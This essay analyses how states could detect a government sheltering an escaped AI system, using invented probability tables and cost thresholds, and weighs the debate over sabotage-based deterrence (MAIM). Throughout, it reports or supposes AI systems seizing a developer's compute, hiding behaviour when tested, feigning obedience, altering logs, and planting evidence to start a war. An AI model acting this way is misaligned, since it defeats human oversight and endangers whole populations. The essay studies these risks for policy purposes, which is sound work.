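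Intercepted messages would help more, since they could show whether officials were giving the system orders or bargaining with it. Messages in which ministers ordered a shutdown, the system refused and the government then made concessions would be as revealing as the photographs from inside Al Kibar. No other sign considered here would distinguish a sheltered AI from a secret national program nearly as well.

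But officials may not know whether their system obeys them. According to Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents in July. Nolan reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. Inc. Russia reports that outside researchers found Astra can recognize when it is being tested and hide how it really behaves.

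A state that stole a model would probably understand it less well than the company that built it. The state's officers might sincerely believe that the model was following orders when it was only waiting for a better opportunity. Honest insiders would then describe the system as obedient, and intercepted messages would give the same impression, even though the state was unknowingly sheltering an uncontrolled AI.

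A government caught attacking other countries might claim that its AI acted on its own, hoping they would retaliate less for an accident. A public statement that a system is out of control is therefore weak evidence that it is. A private message in which a minister asks why the machines are still running would be much stronger evidence, provided the minister did not expect anyone abroad to read it.

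## Combining weak signs and deciding when they justify action

Suppose an agency has found unexplained chip imports, a hidden data center and a sudden improvement in hacking, all in the same country. Each sign has innocent explanations, but a country that isn't sheltering an uncontrolled AI system would rarely show all three. How suspicious the agency should be depends on the signs' likelihood ratios and on the base rate, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

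### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row gives the chance of each explanation before the agency sees any signs, and each of the other rows gives the chance of seeing one sign under each explanation.

| | Sheltering | Secret national program | Ordinary activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 0.1% | 5% | 94.9% |
| Unexplained chip imports | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
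| Hidden facility | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cyber jump | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Network trace from an escaped system | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A hidden facility is slightly less likely if a state is sheltering an escaped AI system than if it is running a national AI program, because the state could use machines abroad. A jump in the state's cyber capabilities is more likely with sheltering, because the escaped system might be better than anything the state could build.

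The calculation is easier to follow with 100,000 imaginary countries. Based on the starting chances, 100 of them are sheltering an AI, 5,000 have a secret national program and 94,900 have only ordinary activity. With each new sign, we remove the countries that do not show it.

| Countries that show | Sheltering | Secret national program | Ordinary activity | Chance of sheltering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
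| No signs required | 100 | 5,000 | 94,900 | 0.1% |
| Chip imports | 60 | 3,000 | 9,490 | 0.5% |
| Also a hidden facility | 24 | 1,500 | 475 | 1.2% |
| Also a cyber jump | 16.8 | 450 | 23.7 | 3.4% |
| Also a network trace | 8.4 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 65% |

About 490 countries remain after the first three signs. For each, there is about a 3 percent chance of sheltering, a 92 percent chance of a secret national program, and a 5 percent chance of ordinary activity. The three signs have nearly ruled out ordinary activity, but they barely help distinguish sheltering from a national program. A national program was 50 times as likely as sheltering at the start and is still 27 times as likely.

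The agency should therefore report two separate judgments, as US officials did for Al Kibar. It can be about 95 percent sure that the country has a hidden AI effort of some kind, but only 3 percent sure that the country is sheltering an uncontrolled system. A minister who heard only the first figure could easily mistake it for the likelihood that the country is sheltering such a system.

The network trace affects the estimate most because it is 50 times as likely under sheltering as under a national program. But that ratio is the easiest to get wrong, since the theft of a model can leave a similar trace. Suppose one national program in five uses a stolen model. If a twentieth of those leave such a trace, the chance of seeing one under a national program is 0.01, as in the table. If a quarter do, the chance is 0.05, and the trace raises the probability of sheltering to only about 27 percent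 instead of 65.

The starting chance matters just as much. If it were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1, all four signs together would raise the chance of sheltering to about 16 percent, and if it were 1 percent, they would raise it to 95 percent. Nobody can say which starting chance is closest, so two careful analysts could agree about every sign and still disagree about the conclusion. An agency would do better to circulate the range internally than to report 65 percent as if it were a measurement.

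### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation multiplies the chances of the signs together, which is correct only if, under each explanation, seeing one sign does not make another more likely.

The imports and the building could easily have the same innocent cause. If a company imports chips for a civil data center that analysts have not yet identified, both the chips and the building will look suspicious. Suppose an ordinary country that shows unexplained imports has a 0.5 chance, instead of 0.05, of also showing an unexplained facility. The number of ordinary countries with the first three signs then rises from about 24 to 237. The probability of ordinary activity rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent, while the probability of a national program falls to 64 percent and that of sheltering to 2.4 percent.

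Adding the network trace would still bring the probability of sheltering to about 64 percent, almost the same as before, because ordinary countries almost never show such a trace. So this mistake mainly affects whether the agency thinks anything is hidden at all.

A link between the cyber jump and the trace would weaken the case for sheltering more. A national program with a stolen model is more likely to show a jump and to leave a trace than one that built its own. Suppose the chance of a jump is 0.7 with a stolen model and 0.2 with a homemade one. If a fifth of programs use stolen models, the average is 0.3, as in the table, and nearly half of the programs that show a jump have stolen models. If a quarter of those leave a trace, the chance of a trace after a jump is about 0.12 instead of 0.05, and the probability of sheltering falls from 27 percent to 14.

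An analyst can look for such links by asking whether a single event could have caused both signs in each pair. If so, the analyst should estimate the chance of the second sign assuming the first has already appeared. Reports can be linked in the same way. If two allied services describe a hidden facility but got the story from the same engineer, the agency has only one independent report.

### When to act

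Whether a given probability justifies a response depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the country is sheltering an uncontrolled AI, *C* the cost of acting when it is not, and *L* the loss from failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

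*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For example, if a wrong response does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 49, the agency should act when the probability that the state is sheltering a system exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. If a wrong response does 1,900 units of harm and a correct one prevents 100, the threshold rises to 1,900/2,000, or 95 percent.

A government can respond in several ways, and each response has its own threshold. For each one, *L* should include only the loss that response would prevent. The costs below are again invented.

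| Response | *C* | *L* | Threshold | Justified at 3%? | Justified at 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer surveillance | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Private confrontation | 10 | 90 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Sanctions | 60 | 90 | 40% | No | Yes |
| Attack | 1,900 | 100 | 95% | No | No |

**Closer surveillance** has a low threshold because it takes few resources and can correct the estimate in either direction. In this example it would be worthwhile even if sheltering were impossible, since the agency would probably want to know more about a secret national program. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spying on a rival's AI progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so the spying can raise tensions.

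**Private confrontation** means telling the government what the agency has found and asking for an explanation, a visit or a shutdown. The main drawback is that it reveals what the agency knows and gives the host time to copy the weights onto a drive and move them. The agency can also offer the government something in return for cooperating. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, lists reassurance and rewards alongside defense and threats as ways of preventing attacks on AI projects. Reassurance and rewards could also make giving up a sheltered AI more attractive than keeping it.

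Governments have argued before about how many inspections ambiguous signs should justify. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The treaty they eventually agreed on did not cover underground tests.

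**Sanctions** hurt the population and trading partners of a country that may have done nothing wrong, and they are harder to withdraw than a private question. They may also fail even if the country is sheltering an uncontrolled AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that weighs consequences and changes its behavior, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect on such a system. Sanctions could still influence the officials who supply its electricity. But those officials can only give up what they control, so demanding that they cut the power to a building is more realistic than demanding that they make the system stop.

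**An attack** has the highest threshold because it kills people, may start a war and cannot be reversed. It may also prevent less harm than its planners hope, since a copy of the weights stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of the data center. The simple rule sets this threshold too low because it counts the costs of acting only when the suspicion is wrong. If bombing a state that really is hosting the system would also start a war, the cost of that war must be subtracted from *L*. If the result is zero or less, no probability is high enough to justify the attack.

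*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related formula for a nuclear first strike. If the strike succeeds with probability π and failure causes destruction *D*, the prize must be at least (1 − π) × *D* / π, plus an allowance for fixed costs. Ignoring fixed costs, the prize must at least equal the destruction if the chance of success is 50 percent, and be at least nine times as large if the chance is 10 percent. According to the paper, this restraint disappears in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate.

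If that were true, early attacks would look much more attractive. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected nuclear forces, or a complete defense against nuclear attack. A host with such forces could therefore still retaliate, so attacking it would remain very dangerous.

### How a very large loss distorts the rule

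The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of *C* and *L*. Suppose an adviser thinks a sheltered AI might eventually take over the world, and raises the loss that an attack would prevent from 100 units to 100,000. The threshold for an attack drops from 95 percent to under 2 percent. The three weak signs, which gave a 3 percent chance of sheltering, would then justify bombing a country that almost certainly has an ordinary secret program.

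The adviser's fear may not be absurd, but the analysis needs equally serious estimates of *C*, which could include a nuclear war, and of the chance that the attack would work. An attack that leaves the weights intact prevents very little of the 100,000-unit loss. The analysis also has to consider all of the roughly 490 imaginary countries that would show the three signs, because a government that bombed them all would be wrong about 28 times for every time it was right.

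Leaders may also act on a poorly supported estimate of *L*. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what decision-makers believe it can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that rivals may be tempted into preventive conflict even when it is deeply uncertain whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Something similar happened with Iraq in 2002, when the fear of missing a real nuclear program made weak evidence easier to accept.

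### Can states watch each other well enough to threaten sabotage?

The best-known proposal for acting against another state's AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced it as a way to deter dangerous races toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

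The proposal concerns state projects, but one of its reasons for sabotage is that a rival might lose control of its AI, so the argument largely applies to sheltering too. The weak point in both cases is that a state has to detect the dangerous project early enough to act, without mistaking an ordinary one for it.

The most detailed criticism of this assumption is Jason Ross Arnold's article in AI Frontiers. He expects both false alarms and missed advances. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold's example of a missed advance is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised US policymakers in January 2025 and cost much less than comparable American models. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow,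 or spread across too many laboratories.

He thinks uncertainty could push both sides toward attacking first. If each believes the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, neither can safely wait for better information. In terms of the rule above, both governments would set *L* so high that almost any suspicion would cross the threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, which is what the inspections were for. MIRI's David Abecassis also thinks that the line Hendrycks has suggested, fully automated AI research, may leave too little time to respond, especially if developers approach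 it in small steps.

Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is unmistakable, detectable in time and traceable to a country, while AI development may be none of these. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might tolerate an American lead rather than risk that.

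Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem with racing toward superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so agreed warnings and steps would be safer than leaving everyone to guess. They say that in most projections automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that the leading projects are easy targets because their security is lax and their data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily.

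Some argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can warn the other side that it has gone too far.

This only partly answers the critics. A country can deter an attack on its power grid without drawing a precise line because it will know when the grid has failed. With AI, the state making the threat may not know whether what it wants to prevent is happening. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the danger exists without MAIM, but that does not show that states can know enough about what their rivals are doing to carry out the threat sensibly.

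It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing but never stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it raises the rival's costs and reveals the rival's intentions.

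Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, rejects threats to attack a rival's AI projects altogether in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no obvious moment to attack. He would have the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, keep watching those projects closely, and make their own societies harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also makes resilience central. A country that could survive a missed case would have a smaller *L*, and so less reason to act on weak evidence.

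The critics have the stronger case when it comes to sheltering. The replies to them mostly concern giant training projects, but a host state could run thousands of parallel requests in a modest building. It could also take in a finished system within days, so there might be no months of automated research to detect. The threshold that matters is whether officials still control the system, which is harder to observe than the size of a data center.

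Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping declared sites under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity becomes impractical first. This favors Abecassis's alternative of drawing the line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing. States could agree, for instance, that any undeclared site above 10 megawatts would lead to an inspection. Nobody would then have to prove that an uncontrolled AI was inside before asking for an inspection, though the rule would not cover smaller sites.

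### Planted evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the signs are genuine, but someone might forge them to get a country sanctioned or attacked. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another nation's communication patterns, coding style and methods of operation.

People have planted false evidence in cyberattacks without AI. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a hidden fingerprint that matched earlier North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the fingerprint did not fit the rest of the file, so somebody had probably copied it there to mislead investigators. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

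The network trace is the sign that forgery would undermine most, because it is the most persuasive sign in the example and one of the easiest to fake. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone planted the trace, whichever explanation is true, the chance of sheltering after all four signs falls from 65 percent to 38 percent. A forger would probably choose a country that already looked suspicious, so the real chance of a planted trace could be higher. If it is 10 percent, the chance of sheltering falls to 15 percent, which by the earlier table would still justify a private confrontation but not sanctions.

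The possibility of forgery limits what any single sign can prove. If there is a 10 percent chance of a planted trace, the trace can favor sheltering over another explanation by at most ten to one, however distinctive it looks. Extra detail does not strengthen the evidence if a forger could have supplied it.

An escaped AI would have reasons to plant false evidence, either to lead investigators to a country where it was not hiding or to make its host's enemy look guilty. It might know which signs to imitate because, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes, developers currently train AI on the practices people use to detect malicious behavior. It might also have been able to alter its developer's logs before it left, since it began inside the developer's network. In that case, matching records from both ends of a transfer would be weaker evidence than they seem.

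A host could use the same skills to hide. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, perhaps with an AI designing the campaign. An agency might therefore see forged signs in an innocent country and very few signs in the guilty one.

The best protection against forgery is evidence that is expensive to fake and reaches the agency in different ways. Forging a server log takes a skilled hacker, while a decoy data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $380 million. Analysts could check whether a trace fits details they have never published, such as the hours when a particular building warms up, and how the agency obtained it. A file sent anonymously during a crisis deserves more suspicion than one the agency found while looking for something else.

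Time to check the evidence is therefore valuable, and a government that has promised to attack at the first sign of danger gives up that time. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) warns that an AI system could start a war nobody wanted. It could do so without weapons of its own by persuading one nuclear power that another was sheltering it.
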